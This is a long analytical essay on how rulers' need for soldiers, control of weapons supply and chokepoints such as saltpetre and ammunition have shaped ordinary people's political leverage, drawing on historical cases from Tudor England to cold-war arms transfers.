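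The Tudor government seems to have understood that it could not take away men's training. After the revolts of 1549 and 1554, it conscripted defeated rebels and sent them to the garrisons around Calais, where their training was useful to the crown and no longer a danger at home.

Skilled archers still needed a steady supply of arrows. A village craftsman could make some, but the Norfolk rebels of 1549 also stole weapons and armour from local storehouses and appointed their own commissioners to requisition supplies.

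Training also affects the two routes to leverage differently. A weapon that is quick to learn helps untrained people fight, if they can get it, but it also lets a ruler replace soldiers who refuse to serve with almost anyone else. A weapon that takes years to learn makes experienced fighters harder to replace, although a ruler with enough money can look for them abroad. Italian city-states did this when they hired foreign soldiers in place of their own citizens, a change that Leeson and Piano (2021) set out to explain in *The golden age of mercenaries*. The bargaining power of skilled fighters therefore depends partly on how many of them the ruler needs.

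## The view that the number of fighters needed decides

Stanislav Andreski built a theory of social inequality on the number of fighters a ruler needs. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he argued that economic power is ultimately derivative and that the only irreducible power is "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence". The quotation comes from Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog post about his work. If he was right, whoever controls the armed forces will usually prevail, and the number of people who share the rewards will depend on how many the armed forces require.

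He called his measure the *military participation ratio*:

Military participation ratio = people in armed service ÷ total population

Andreski expected a high ratio to reduce inequality and a low one to increase it. His argument depends mainly on whom the ruler needs as fighters rather than on who is able to fight. A ruler who depends on a few thousand knights has to keep only the knights content, while a ruler who depends on a quarter of the country's men has to offer something to peasants and labourers too. Andreski checked the idea against many societies, including ancient Greece, Japan, Poland and modern Europe, though he gave most of them only a few pages.

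He treated the *facility of suppression*, meaning how easily rulers can put down the rest of the population, as a separate variable, which bears on people's ability to fight. The distinction is useful because a weapon may change one variable and not the other. For example, a battery of coastal missiles might replace thousands of soldiers in a war against a foreign navy but be useless against a crowd.

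Andreski thought suppression was getting easier because of better transport, better communication and "the increasing preponderance of organized armed forces over the unarmed population". According to Liberty and Power, he also thought that growing armies encourage hierarchy under a single authority, so a high ratio of soldiers to population might spread wealth without making anyone freer.

### When an army shrinks from 5 per cent of the population to 0.5 per cent

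Suppose a country has 10 million people, including 2 million men fit to serve, and its ruler needs an army of 500,000. The military participation ratio is 5 per cent. If a new weapon lets 50,000 soldiers do the same work, the ratio falls to 0.5 per cent.

If E is the number of eligible men and S is the number of soldiers the ruler needs, the army runs short only when more than E − S men refuse to serve. The table adds a third case, an army of 15 per cent, roughly what France raised in the First World War.

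| Army as a share of the population | Soldiers needed | Share of eligible men who must refuse before the army runs short |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500,000 | More than 25% |
| 5% | 500,000 | More than 75% |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | More than 97.5% |

If a movement persuaded 80 per cent of eligible men to stay at home, the ruler would have 400,000 willing men. That would be 100,000 too few with the old weapon, but the new one would require only 50,000. According to Scientia, modern autocrats need "fewer loyal men" largely for this reason.

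The price of the weapon does not appear in this calculation.

The table probably overstates how easily the ruler can find soldiers, since some willing men will be unsuitable or will want more pay. But it shows that a ruler can raise a very large army and still have plenty of choice among recruits. At 5 per cent, three-quarters of the eligible men would have to refuse together to leave the ruler short of soldiers.

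### Why a large army may cost the ruler more than wages

*Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) explains why states with large armies began to provide public services. In its model, a ruling elite needs soldiers to make an effort, and it can motivate them with a share of the spoils or with things that the whole population enjoys. Spoils have to be divided, so each soldier's share shrinks as the army grows. If the elite sets aside 5 million crowns for the victors, each soldier gets 100 crowns in an army of 50,000 but only 10 in an army of 500,000. A school system that costs 5 million crowns does not become ten times less valuable to each soldier in the larger army.

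The services motivate soldiers only if defeat would take them away, so the model also predicts that governments will favour services that a foreign conqueror would not provide.

Some of the history fits this view. Defence, courts and police took about 60 per cent of public spending in Europe between 1850 and 1870 and about 30 per cent between 1920 and 1938, as other services grew. In 1917, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced plans for public housing and better public health after the war. However, industrialisation and wider voting rights could also have changed government spending. Alesina and colleagues mention that Nazi propaganda promised the "biggest welfare state in the world" after victory. A government that needs soldiers may therefore offer them welfare without giving them a say in government.

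### Railways made the mass army possible

Andreski's theory does not explain why rulers need more soldiers at some times than at others. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage investigated this in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012; final version 2014), using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their averages for years in which a great power was at war are as follows.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of the population |
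|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the share of the population in them hardly changed. That share then doubled, mostly because of the two world wars.

They attribute the rise of mass armies to transport. Before railways, soldiers could walk to a battle, but somebody had to carry their food and ammunition, so most armies lived off the land they marched through. An army of millions would soon have starved. Railways made it possible to feed such an army, and the telegraph allowed generals to command it. Later, missiles and other precision weapons let states destroy distant targets without sending large numbers of men, which made mass armies less attractive.

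Onorato and colleagues compared armies before and after 1789, 1859 and 1970. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, great powers at war fielded about 2 million more men on average and mobilised an extra 2.1 per cent of their populations. After 1970, around the time effective cruise missiles arrived, mobilisation fell by about 2 percentage points. They found no significant change after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the mass army. Even in France, the army of 1794 was only 2.7 per cent of the population.

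A direct measure of railways gave a similar result, with each additional 1,000 kilometres of track associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. This could be because states that wanted large armies built more railways, but the paper cites research showing that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise their railways, and that nationalised networks then grew more slowly. The British navy, which did not travel by rail, provides another check. Its number of sailors rose by a little over 150 per cent between 1813 and 1917, while the British army grew by 1,231 per cent.

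The evidence on precision weapons is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears if one leaves out both world wars. Nuclear weapons also fit the data about as well as cruise missiles do.

Cheap guns play little part in this account. The paper acknowledges that breech-loading rifles made large armies more useful, but it does not test the effect of gun prices. Although Hoffman's evidence shows that guns became cheaper to make for centuries before the industrial revolution, the share of the population under arms barely changed for most of that time. Cheap guns were therefore clearly not enough to produce the mass army, though they may have been necessary.

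Railways may also have raised both of Andreski's variables, making people more necessary as soldiers and less able to revolt. A government that can send a million men to the frontier by train can also send a regiment to a rebellious town before the rebels have organised.

### Whether soldiers got the vote

If being needed gives people leverage, large armies should lead to concessions. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested this by studying conscription and the right to vote since the Napoleonic Wars. They distinguished two explanations, which closely match the two routes to leverage. In one, governments give conscripts the vote because men will not accept a duty to die for a state that denies them political rights. In the other, conscription trains and gathers men who might overthrow the government.

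The explanations predict different timing for extending the vote. Governments should extend it during a war if they need to justify the sacrifice. If they fear revolution, the danger comes just after the war, when the soldiers are free to turn on them but still have their weapons. Fear of revolution should also produce broader reforms, such as ending a king's control over who forms the government.

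They examined 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote and found 47 extensions of voting rights. In countries without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5 per cent a year, in war or peace. In countries with conscription, it was 11.9 per cent in wartime and 2.3 per cent in peacetime, and the peacetime figure was not significantly different from that for countries without conscription. They found no such pattern when only women gained the vote, which makes it less likely that war and conscription simply coincided with a general spread of voting rights.

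This is probably the best statistical support for the idea that being needed wins concessions, though 47 extensions is not many. The result is also narrow, since Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, either in general or after wars. The need for fighters also can't explain every extension of the vote, because Britain widened its electorate in 1867 and 1884, decades before it introduced conscription.

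The direction of causation is not always clear either. Onorato and colleagues found that the share of the population mobilised in wartime was about 1.3 percentage points higher in democracies than in other great powers. Giving people the vote may make it easier to raise an army, even where it was not done for that purpose.

### Rulers can use force or propaganda

A conscript who refuses to serve may face prison or a firing squad. The French crown conscripted men at intervals from 1636, and Russia conscripted them from the early eighteenth century, long before either gave ordinary men a vote. Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906. For much of this period, wealthier men in many countries could avoid service or pay for a substitute, so those who served were people with little power to object. France did not end the purchase of substitutes until 1872.

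Governments can force men to join an army more easily than they can force them to fight well, which is why Alesina and colleagues concentrate on effort. In their model, rulers can obtain effort by building schools, but they can do it more cheaply by spending money on making soldiers hate the enemy. Soldiers then fight hard because they dread foreign rule, even if their own government has done little for them.

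In the model, this kind of propaganda substitutes for public services. States that collect little tax, or that face an enemy with much better services, choose propaganda, and their elites keep more of the revenue. By contrast, teaching people a common language and culture works best alongside public services, because people with similar tastes can agree on which services they want.

Two countries might therefore have the same military participation ratio and treat their people very differently. The model thus reveals a weakness in Andreski's theory, because the ratio measures how many people serve but not what persuaded them to. The model does not show how often countries have differed in this way.

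### Rulers can hire outsiders

From the middle of the thirteenth century, the rulers of most Italian city-states also avoided depending on their subjects, by replacing citizen soldiers with foreign mercenaries. These mercenaries were notorious for robbing their employers and deserting in battle. Leeson and Piano argue that rulers tolerated this because mercenaries had no interest in local politics, while armed citizens might depose their rulers. Citizen militias had done so in Florence in 1250 and in Genoa in 1257.

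Their model makes the choice explicit. Let c be the share of the army made up of citizens, g the share of citizens who support the ruler, w the wealth he gets from ruling, and v the share of that wealth he would lose to an army made up entirely of mercenaries. He chooses c to maximise:

[1 − c(1 − g)] × w[1 − v(1 − c)]

The first bracket is his chance of staying in power, and the rest is the wealth he keeps if he does. Suppose mercenaries would cost him 40 per cent of his wealth, so v is 0.4. He will use only citizens if at least 71 per cent of them support him, and only mercenaries if no more than a third do. If half support him, a quarter of his army should be citizens.

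In the model, citizens and mercenaries are equally good soldiers and cost the same to employ. In practice mercenaries cost more, so a ruler who hired them probably needed his subjects less as soldiers and more as taxpayers. Taxpayers may therefore have gained some of the leverage that fighting men had held.

The evidence comes from Florence and Venice. Florence suffered repeated coups and came to rely on foreign soldiers. In 1341 it sent 2,040 cavalrymen to fight Pisa, and 98 per cent of them were mercenaries. Venice, which was politically stable, continued to use mainly its own citizens, and most of the exceptions came soon after plots or revolts. The comparison covers only two cities and relies on qualitative evidence. Still, Leeson and Piano have reasonable replies to several rival explanations. For example, Florence began to hire mercenaries in large numbers a century before the Black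 Death, so the plague cannot explain why it did so.

When Venice later needed more soldiers than its own population could supply, it offered its mercenaries pensions, land and citizenship. The need for soldiers did lead to concessions in this case, but they went to foreigners.

Foreign soldiers also distort the ratio of army size to population. The highest figure before the twentieth century in Onorato and colleagues' data is Sweden's in 1632, when its army equalled 19 per cent of its population. Many of those soldiers were not Swedish. In several important battles towards the end of the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command. Taking the 19 per cent at face value would therefore greatly overestimate how much the Swedish crown needed Swedes as soldiers.

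### Large armies can also keep dictators in power

In *Coercive Capacity and the Prospects for Democratization* (2012), Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that more soldiers per inhabitant were associated with fewer transitions to democracy, which seems to contradict Andreski. They took the number of soldiers as a sign of how well a regime can repress its opponents. Andreski used almost the same ratio, but as a sign of how many people the rulers must satisfy. If an army shrinks from 5 per cent of the population to 0.5 per cent, his theory predicts that the people will lose leverage, while Albertus and Menaldo's finding suggests that democracy will become more likely.

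Both could be right about different armies. Most soldiers in a long foreign war are there because the state cannot win without them. In peacetime, a dictator may keep a large army mainly to control the population, and may pay the soldiers well enough that they defend the regime. This would fit Ingesson and colleagues' finding that conscription makes little difference to voting rights except in wartime. A dictator who expects a revolt may also recruit more soldiers, in which case the danger of revolt partly explains the army's size.

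A headcount also does not measure repression very well. *Strength in Numbers?*, a study of authoritarian regimes, notes that researchers often use security spending or personnel numbers as a proxy for the capacity to repress. In its model, higher spending goes with lower capacity when the security services are corrupt. A count of soldiers also cannot show whether they would obey an order to shoot, whether anyone could replace them, or whether their main job is to fight foreigners or to monitor their fellow citizens.

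### When being needed becomes leverage

Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to serve, the ruler cannot easily replace them, and they can act together.

People can refuse to serve without doing so openly, by deserting, hiding from recruiters or fighting badly. A government that needs effort from its soldiers as well as numbers has reason to prevent this. Canada faced strong opposition to conscription during the First World War, and in 1917 it gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and people under 21. A government can offer less in return for service when it punishes refusal more harshly and reliably.

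How easily a ruler can replace soldiers depends on more than the number of eligible men. A ruler may be able to hire foreigners, recruit from a loyal minority or buy machines that do the same work, and these could now include AI systems that replace soldiers and workers. The people who are hard to replace may also be outside the army. Britain gave the vote to many women over 30 in 1918, and Ingesson and colleagues attribute this mainly to women's part in the war effort. Andreski's ratio excludes such people because it measures only armed service.

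Collective organisation matters because a single soldier who refuses is easy to punish. Armies bring many people together, but they also divide them into units, watch them and train them to obey. Ingesson and colleagues doubt that conscripts in a well-run army can easily coordinate a refusal. Conscripts helped to carry out the Chilean coup of 1973, although French conscripts defeated a revolt against President Charles de Gaulle by disobeying their superiors. The guilds of Florence had already organised the city's militiamen of 1250 for politics, an advantage that most conscripts lack.

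Even when service brings rewards, they may go to some groups and not others. Levy (2012), in *Rewarding Sacrifice*, calls the ability to turn military service into rights and status in civilian life "convertibility". He hypothesizes that a high military participation ratio, an external threat and a political culture that ties citizenship to service all increase it. In Israel, he argues, the exclusion of Palestinian citizens from the army helped raise the standing of Jewish immigrants from Muslim countries, a group outside the elite that did serve.

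A ruler's need for soldiers may end with the war, so soldiers who bargain for higher wages can lose them at demobilisation. A vote gives them some power over the government even after it no longer needs them to fight.

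## The view that control of production and supply decides

Soldiers who lose their bargaining power when a war ends may still be able to fight, but only if they keep their weapons and can go on using them. In the lectures published as *General Economic History*, the sociologist Max Weber distinguished soldiers who equip themselves from those whose horses, arms and provisions come from a military overlord. He considered this distinction as fundamental to social history as whether workers or capitalists own the means of production.

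Ownership of weapons affects soldiers' obedience much as ownership of tools affects workers' obedience. A weaver who owns a loom can fall out with a merchant and keep weaving, while a factory hand who walks out leaves the loom behind. Similarly, a knight who quarrelled with his king could ride home with his own horse and armour and remain dangerous, but a soldier who gets his gun, food and cartridges from the king's stores is much less of a threat once the deliveries stop. Weber described how lords made armies personally dependent on them by feeding and equipping the troops from the lords' own granaries and armouries.

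This argument is about people's ability to fight. A ruler who controls supply can arm many of his subjects and still limit how long they could fight him.

When soldiers equip themselves, power moves from the ruler to whoever can pay for the equipment, so price still determines how many people gain power. Weber thought western cities began as associations of men who could afford to arm and train themselves, and that at first only the knightly families took an active part in them. He also mentioned Vaiçali, a free city in ancient India, where a man who could supply an elephant for the army was a full citizen.

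Weber attributed the rise of democracy to rulers' need for fighters. Disciplined infantry proved superior to aristocratic heroes, so cities needed ordinary men and had to "put arms, and along with arms political power, into their hands". His examples were the hoplites, the heavy infantry of ancient Greece, and the guild armies of medieval towns. Many of these men also owned their equipment, so it is hard to tell how much ownership added to their political power.

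A group can also control its own supply when no member could do so alone. According to *Towns and Defence in Later Medieval Germany*, even small towns had large numbers of cannon by the early fifteenth century and could make more. Brunswick was making its own gunpowder in 1430, although other places struggled to find saltpetre. Few townsmen could have bought a cannon, so a test based on price would class it as a ruler's weapon, yet these towns did not need a prince to supply them. Towns also restricted supply to outsiders. Strassburg let its gunfounder take outside work only after he had finished the city's orders, and in 1385 Rostock and its neighbours banned the casting of guns for outsiders. But a town council could turn its cannon on its own poor, so this is better evidence for the independence of towns than for the leverage of ordinary people.

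### How long a force can keep fighting

A simple formula shows how ammunition limits a force:

Days of fighting = stock of rounds ÷ (number of fighters × rounds per fighter per day)

Suppose 10,000 fighters buy rifles at $500 each, for a total of $5 million. If each fires 20 rounds a day at $0.50 a round, the force uses 200,000 rounds and spends $100,000 every day. After 50 days it has spent as much on ammunition as on rifles. If the rifles had cost half as much, the saving would have paid for only 25 more days of firing.

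If the force starts with 2 million rounds and receives no more, it can fight for 10 days. Another 10,000 recruits would cut this to five days, so an armed movement that grows without resupply can run out of ammunition sooner.

To allow for resupply, one subtracts daily deliveries from daily use before dividing. The table shows how long the original 10,000 fighters could last with and without 50,000 smuggled rounds a day.

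| Rounds per fighter per day | Days without deliveries | Days with deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | No limit |

If the force fires 20 rounds a day, smugglers who bring in a quarter of that amount extend its fighting by only about three days. If it fires 5 rounds a day, the same deliveries keep it fighting indefinitely. A supplier may therefore be able to stop a force from fighting major battles but not to disarm it. Whether the force can still win concessions depends on how much harm it can do at the lower rate.

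Professional armies plan around the same gap. In a US Army course, *Computing Required Supply Rate* defines the required rate as the rounds per weapon per day that a force would need to operate without restrictions, and *Computing Controlled Supply Rate* defines the controlled rate as what the available ammunition, transport and facilities can support. In the example, the required rate is 20 rounds, but deliveries can support only 5 once the original stock is gone.

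How much ammunition a fighter uses depends partly on training. Small Arms Survey's *Rounding out the Gun* (2005) notes that assault rifles use a lot of ammunition and that some armed groups fire excessively because they lack training and discipline. A weapon that anyone can learn to use in a few weeks may therefore leave its users more dependent on whoever sells the ammunition.

A rifle is useless without ammunition, even if it was free. Small Arms Survey (2005) describes soldiers who threw working guns into the Ubangi River, in central Africa, because they had no cartridges for them. Small Arms Survey (2010) reports that in 2007, Toposa and Turkana herders in the Southern Sudanese village of Natinga fired all their ammunition in one dispute, then settled it peacefully. Nobody had cut off their supply to make them talk, so the case shows that fighting depends on ammunition, but not that a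 supplier can use this dependence to get what it wants.

### What makes a buyer dependent

Most research on supply control concerns governments that import arms. Christian Catrina's *Arms Transfers and Dependence* (1988) weighs the military strength that imports provide against the dependence they may cause. Dependence is determined mainly by whether the buyer has other suppliers, whether it can produce arms at home, and how far it can provide its own spare parts, training and maintenance. These factors matter most when the buyer faces a serious threat, since a country with no likely enemy loses little if deliveries stop.

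Whether a buyer has alternatives depends on more than the number of factories in the world. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023), a policy brief that adapts Catrina's list, also lists the buyer's money, ideological flexibility, diplomatic isolation and ability to convert to new weapons. Pakistan turned to China whenever the United States suspended arms transfers. During the cold war, however, China mostly supplied small arms and other less advanced equipment, which could not replace everything the Americans had provided. Pakistan still valued its American F-16 fighters and made some narrow concessions to keep them supplied and maintained.

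Producing arms at home takes longer but can reduce dependence permanently. The American embargo on Turkey from 1975 to 1978 encouraged Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and over the following decades the imported share of its defence equipment fell from 70 to 30 per cent. A supplier that withholds arms may therefore reduce its future control over the buyer.

Parts and maintenance still tie Turkey to the F-16, however. Turkey is the jet's largest foreign operator, and the Stimson Center argues that switching to another aircraft would mean costly changes to Turkey's logistics and maintenance. Buying a few aircraft from another supplier would not end this dependence, because the F-16s would still need the same parts and the new aircraft would need different ones. Buyers may also depend on foreign mechanics, as Afghanistan's air force did before 2021.

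Dependence may influence a government even when no supplier carries out a threat. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, studied nine states in long rivalries during the cold war. For some of them, arms shipments encouraged a more hostile foreign policy, but dependence on one or a few suppliers moderated this effect. Realistic changes in dependence shifted the level of conflict by 5 to 25 per cent of its average. This effect is meaningful but far from complete control, and it did not appear in all nine states.

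Catrina's determinants also apply to people who want to resist their own ruler. They usually have less money than a government, no arms industry and no legal way to import weapons. But they may need only rifles, which many countries make and which can be repaired without a foreign contractor.

### When a chokepoint gives real control

A chokepoint is a source of supply that users cannot easily avoid. Catrina's determinants and the endurance formula together suggest that it gives the supplier real control when five conditions hold:

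1. There are few suppliers, or they act together.
2. Users have no adequate substitute.
3. Users hold small stocks.
4. They consume those stocks quickly.
5. The supplier is willing to cut them off, and to keep doing so.

When a supplier withholds deliveries, the user runs out only if its stock lasts for less time than it needs to find a replacement and less time than the supplier is willing to keep withholding. Small stocks and fast consumption reduce how long the stock lasts, while a lack of suppliers and substitutes makes a replacement take longer to find.

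If D is 10 days, T is 30 and W is 60, the user goes without supplies for 20 days. With enough stored for 40 days, it would have found a replacement before running out. If the supplier had been willing to hold out for only a week, the user's stores would have lasted until supply resumed.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far three products meet the first four conditions.

| Condition | Rifles | Rifle cartridges | Parts for advanced fighter aircraft |
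|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | No | No | Yes |
| No adequate substitute | No | Partly, since they must fit the gun | Usually |
| Small stocks | No | Varies | Varies |
| Fast consumption | No | Yes, in heavy fighting | Moderate |

Suppliers can therefore exert strong control through parts for fighter aircraft but little through rifles. Cartridges fall in between because combatants use them up quickly but can often find another seller. The chips used to train AI models also come from few suppliers, but unlike cartridges, they can be used repeatedly.

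A supplier's willingness to cut off supplies depends on politics and money, so it cannot be judged from a table of products. A supplier that stops selling loses income and may frighten its other customers. Rumley and Dugit-Gros argue in *How Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine Is Reshaping the Global Arms Market* that relying too heavily on a single source, whether American or Russian, has become a liability since the invasion. Countries have responded by considering their own production or looking for other sellers. Part of the problem was that Western stockpiles were too small to meet everyone's needs. A shortage hurts the buyer just as a deliberate cut-off does, but a supplier with nothing to offer in return for obedience gains no leverage from it.

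Even a successful cut-off may fail to change what the user does. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, identifies four possible responses by a client state whose patron withholds weapons: giving in, bargaining, enduring the loss or finding other suppliers. The choice depends on whether the client has another source and whether it thinks the patron is committed to its security. A client that endures the loss may become much weaker but no more obedient. A ruler facing a revolt may only need to weaken the rebels, but a foreign patron usually wants its client to do what it asks.

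### The objection that supply leaks

Critics can reply that real supply networks are too porous to control, because fighters can get ammunition from smugglers, rival suppliers or local workshops, or capture it. There is good evidence that all these sources exist, so the dispute is over how much they provide.

Small Arms Survey (2014) examined ammunition from conflict zones and traced it to facilities in 39 countries. Chinese and Soviet or Russian plants had produced 37 per cent of the samples, a large share but far from a monopoly. More than half of the samples dated from the cold war. Shooters use up cartridges and need new supplies, but warehouses can store cartridges for decades, although they become unstable as they age. Gobinet and Gramizzi, in *Scraping the Barrel*, describe a surplus market in which governments sell ammunition they no longer want and buyers get cheap, compatible rounds.

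This evidence makes a worldwide chokepoint in rifle ammunition very unlikely. It is less informative about any particular force's supply, because a survey can count only the cartridges that reached the fighters. A group may have ammunition from ten countries but only a quarter of what it needs.

Local workshops do less to get around supply control than they appear to, because making guns does not produce more cartridges. Gunsmiths in Ghana make weapons to fit whatever ammunition they can get, and people in Bougainville and the Solomon Islands made some guns by hand to fit cartridges left over from the Second World War. Capturing ammunition also has a limit, since a raid that uses 2,000 rounds has to bring back more than 2,000 to improve the attackers' supply.

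The number of sellers of advanced weapons is growing. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points to new exporters and describes North Korea and Taiwan as important suppliers of missile components. More exporters should make any single one less powerful. But production spread across many countries could create new chokepoints if every finished missile needs a component that only one country makes.

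The best evidence would come from cut-offs that a supplier imposed for reasons unrelated to how well its client was fighting. Otherwise, the supplier may have abandoned a force that was already losing. Researchers would need to know how much ammunition the force had stored, how much continued to arrive, and how its fighting changed. A high price for cartridges would be good evidence of a shortage if fighters were also using fewer rounds, but, as with rifles, the price alone would not be enough.

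The supply view also predicts that a force with large stocks will weaken later than one with small stocks, and that a force's aircraft will stop flying before its riflemen stop shooting. If forces usually replace what they have lost before their stocks run out, the critics are right. If forces run short but concede nothing, supply control can determine who can fight without giving the supplier much influence over what they fight for.

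## Whether state control of saltpetre, gunpowder and arms-making disarmed the people

Early modern governments often worked harder to control gunpowder than guns. A musket could last for years, but it needed a continuing supply of powder. Orwell credited the musket with making revolutions possible because people could produce it almost anywhere, but he did not ask whether they could produce the powder too. If they could not, a ruler could limit their ability to fight without confiscating their guns.

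### Why saltpetre was the scarce ingredient

Gunpowder is a mixture of charcoal and sulphur, which burn, and saltpetre (potassium nitrate), which supplies the oxygen. Charcoal and sulphur were cheap and plentiful in England, but saltpetre came from the continent at great expense, according to *Saltpeter*, a Reviews in History review of a book by the historian David Cressy. Saltpetre was also the main ingredient. *The Indian Saltpeter Trade, the Military Revolution, and the Rise of Britain* (Frey, 2009) puts it at 60 to 75 per cent of the weight of gunpowder.

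The raw materials for saltpetre were common. Bacteria produce nitrates when dung, urine and plants decay. Makers piled these up. *Calcium gunpowder* (2015) explains that they added lime because rotting matter is too acidic for the bacteria. They kept the heap moist, turned it often and waited for up to a year. Then they washed out the nitrates with water, filtered the liquid through potash and boiled it for a long time, which took a lot of firewood.

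Making enough gunpowder for an army was difficult. According to Military History Now's *How An Alarming Shortage of Gunpowder Nearly Ended America’s Bid for Independence* (2012), a barrel of soil from the floor of an American tobacco barn yielded saltpetre for nearly a pound of powder. English muskets around 1600 used about an ounce per shot, according to Stewart's *The London Gunmakers and the Ordnance Office, 1590-1637*. At that rate, a barrel of soil supplied at most 16 shots. If 10,000 men each fired 20 rounds in a day, they would use 12,500 pounds of powder, which would take more than 12,500 barrels of soil to replace. A farmer could therefore make enough powder to hunt with, but a rebel army needed soil from a great many barns and a lot of time.

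India had a large natural advantage in producing saltpetre. In Bihar, in the north-east, monsoon floods drew saltpetre out of the ground and left it as a crust when the water evaporated. Bihar also had firewood, cheap labour and a navigable river, and Frey considers it the only place that combined all the conditions for efficient production.

### Digging up English barns

England imported as much as 90 per cent of its saltpetre when Elizabeth I became queen in 1558, and her government feared that a religiously divided Europe might cut off the supply. The government looked for sellers in Russia and north Africa, then licensed agents, called saltpetremen, to dig wherever they found suitable soil. They dug mainly in stables, dovecotes and cellars. By the end of Elizabeth's reign, they supplied up to half of the kingdom's annual needs.

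*Saltpeter* (Cressy, 2013) describes how the crown's agents also dug in homes, barns and even churches. Opponents challenged the legality of the digging in 1606 and won some concessions, but the Thirty Years War then increased the demand for powder. In 1637, a saltpetreman badly damaged the pigeon house of Christopher Wren, father of the architect. Wren could complain directly to Charles I because he was an officer of the Order of the Garter. Few victims had such connections, and the crown almost always took its agents' side.

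Some of these complaints reached Parliament. According to Reviews in History, the digging up of Oxfordshire churches was part of the background to the Petition of Right of 1628, which affirmed subjects' rights against the crown. The Grand Remonstrance, Parliament's later list of grievances against Charles, protested against the "vexation and oppression" of the saltpetremen.

In this case the crown needed its subjects for their soil rather than for military service. A single landowner had little bargaining power because the saltpetremen could dig without his consent, but landowners could resist more effectively by complaining together in Parliament. Saltpetre was still a small grievance compared with taxes and religion, so it probably added to the opposition to Charles but did little to create it.

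The crown does not seem to have been trying to disarm anyone. Morris (2000), in *The Role of the Government in the Import Substitution of Sailcloth, Cordage*, argues that the need to raise money influenced all of the crown's dealings with the powder industry between 1558 and 1642. A crown that profits from powder has reason to stop unlicensed makers from competing, but also to find customers.

### Almost any blacksmith could make a gun

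Gunmaking was much harder to monopolise. Stewart found that the English government's Ordnance Office bought guns from blacksmiths, armourers, merchants and, in one case, a grocer. Almost any craftsman with a forge could make a crude gun that met the government's lax standards.

Proposals to regulate the trade repeatedly failed. In 1572, Parliament considered a bill under which one London company would have tested and stamped every gun. Most members rejected it because they feared it would raise prices and restrict gunmaking to a handful of London craftsmen. In 1581 the gunmakers asked for their own company, but they did not get one until 1637. Meanwhile guns became cheaper. The price the government paid for a musket fell from about 20 shillings in 1596 to 16 shillings in 1602, partly because gunmakers competed for its large orders.

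The government's influence came mainly from being almost the only lawful customer. When it stopped buying after the war with Spain ended, the number of known London gunmakers had fallen to five by 1607. But most of the others had probably gone back to making nails and horseshoes, and they kept their forges and their skills. When orders returned, the number of craftsmen supplying guns rose from 12 in 1620 to at least 26 a year later, and by 1637 there were more than 100. Stewart contrasts this with powder-making, which took many months or even years to establish.

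Musketeers could also make their own bullets. Gunmakers could not bore every barrel to the same size, so each gun came with a mould for casting lead shot to fit it. The soldier depended on others for lead and powder, but not for a particular kind of cartridge.

Guns from many workshops are hard for a government to control, but also hard for an army to supply with ammunition. *A Most Intricate Department* (Barna 1984), a thesis on how the American revolutionaries equipped their army, describes the confusion that weapons of different calibres caused. As late as the winter at Valley Forge, George Washington had to order units to exchange muskets in the hope that each company, at least, would need only one size of ammunition.

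### Parliament took the powder mills

When civil war broke out in England in 1642, most of the powder mills were in or near London, as was the main store, in the Tower. Parliament held the capital and also controlled mills at Portsmouth and Hull. Royalist saltpetre producers could meet only a fraction of the king's needs, so he relied on imports to keep fighting. According to Reviews in History, this shortage probably contributed to his defeat.

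Charles also turned to men whom his officials had once pursued. The Power of Petitioning's *1668, William Baber, a gunpowder maker, requests payment for providing powder* describes a Bristol family that made powder without a licence. The authorities outlawed William Baber, his son and another relative in 1603. In 1631, officials complained that Baber and another powder-maker had bartered with a saltpetreman for the king's saltpetre and moved it to Bristol at night in sacks and barrels. The wooded valleys around Bristol made this trade easy to hide. During the war, the Babers moved to Oxford, the king's headquarters, and became his leading suppliers.

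They delivered nearly 150 barrels in the first six months of 1643. If each barrel held 100 pounds and each musket shot took an ounce, that was enough for about 240,000 shots, or 24 for each man in an army of 10,000, with none left for cannon. Illicit makers could therefore evade the royal monopoly for years and still make far less powder than a war required.

This case counts against the idea that a powder monopoly protects a ruler, because Parliament captured much of Charles's powder industry at the start of the war. Keeping the mills and the main store near London made them easier to supervise in peacetime, but also meant that whoever took London got most of the powder.

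Parliament's victory only partly reflected popular leverage, since many of its leaders were wealthy landowners. Parliament also resumed the digging for saltpetre that it had condemned. By October 1643, its agents could search stables, pigeon houses and other outbuildings, though only between sunrise and sunset.

### Indian saltpetre and Lavoisier's reforms

Saltpetre from India eventually ended the conflict over digging. In the 1630s, Charles I struggled to obtain 288 tons a year. Under Charles II, the East India Company's imports exceeded 1,000 tons in several years. The government no longer had to dig up private property, which was a relief to the owners but also ended any bargaining power they had gained from the crown's need for their soil.

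The British victory at Plassey in 1757 began the conquest of Bengal and Bihar. According to Frey, this gave Britain control of 70 per cent of the world's saltpetre production. Britain was in a strong position by the chokepoint test because it had most of the supply, gunpowder had no good substitute, and armies used it up quickly. The French blamed their defeat in the Seven Years War, which ended in 1763, on a shortage of saltpetre.

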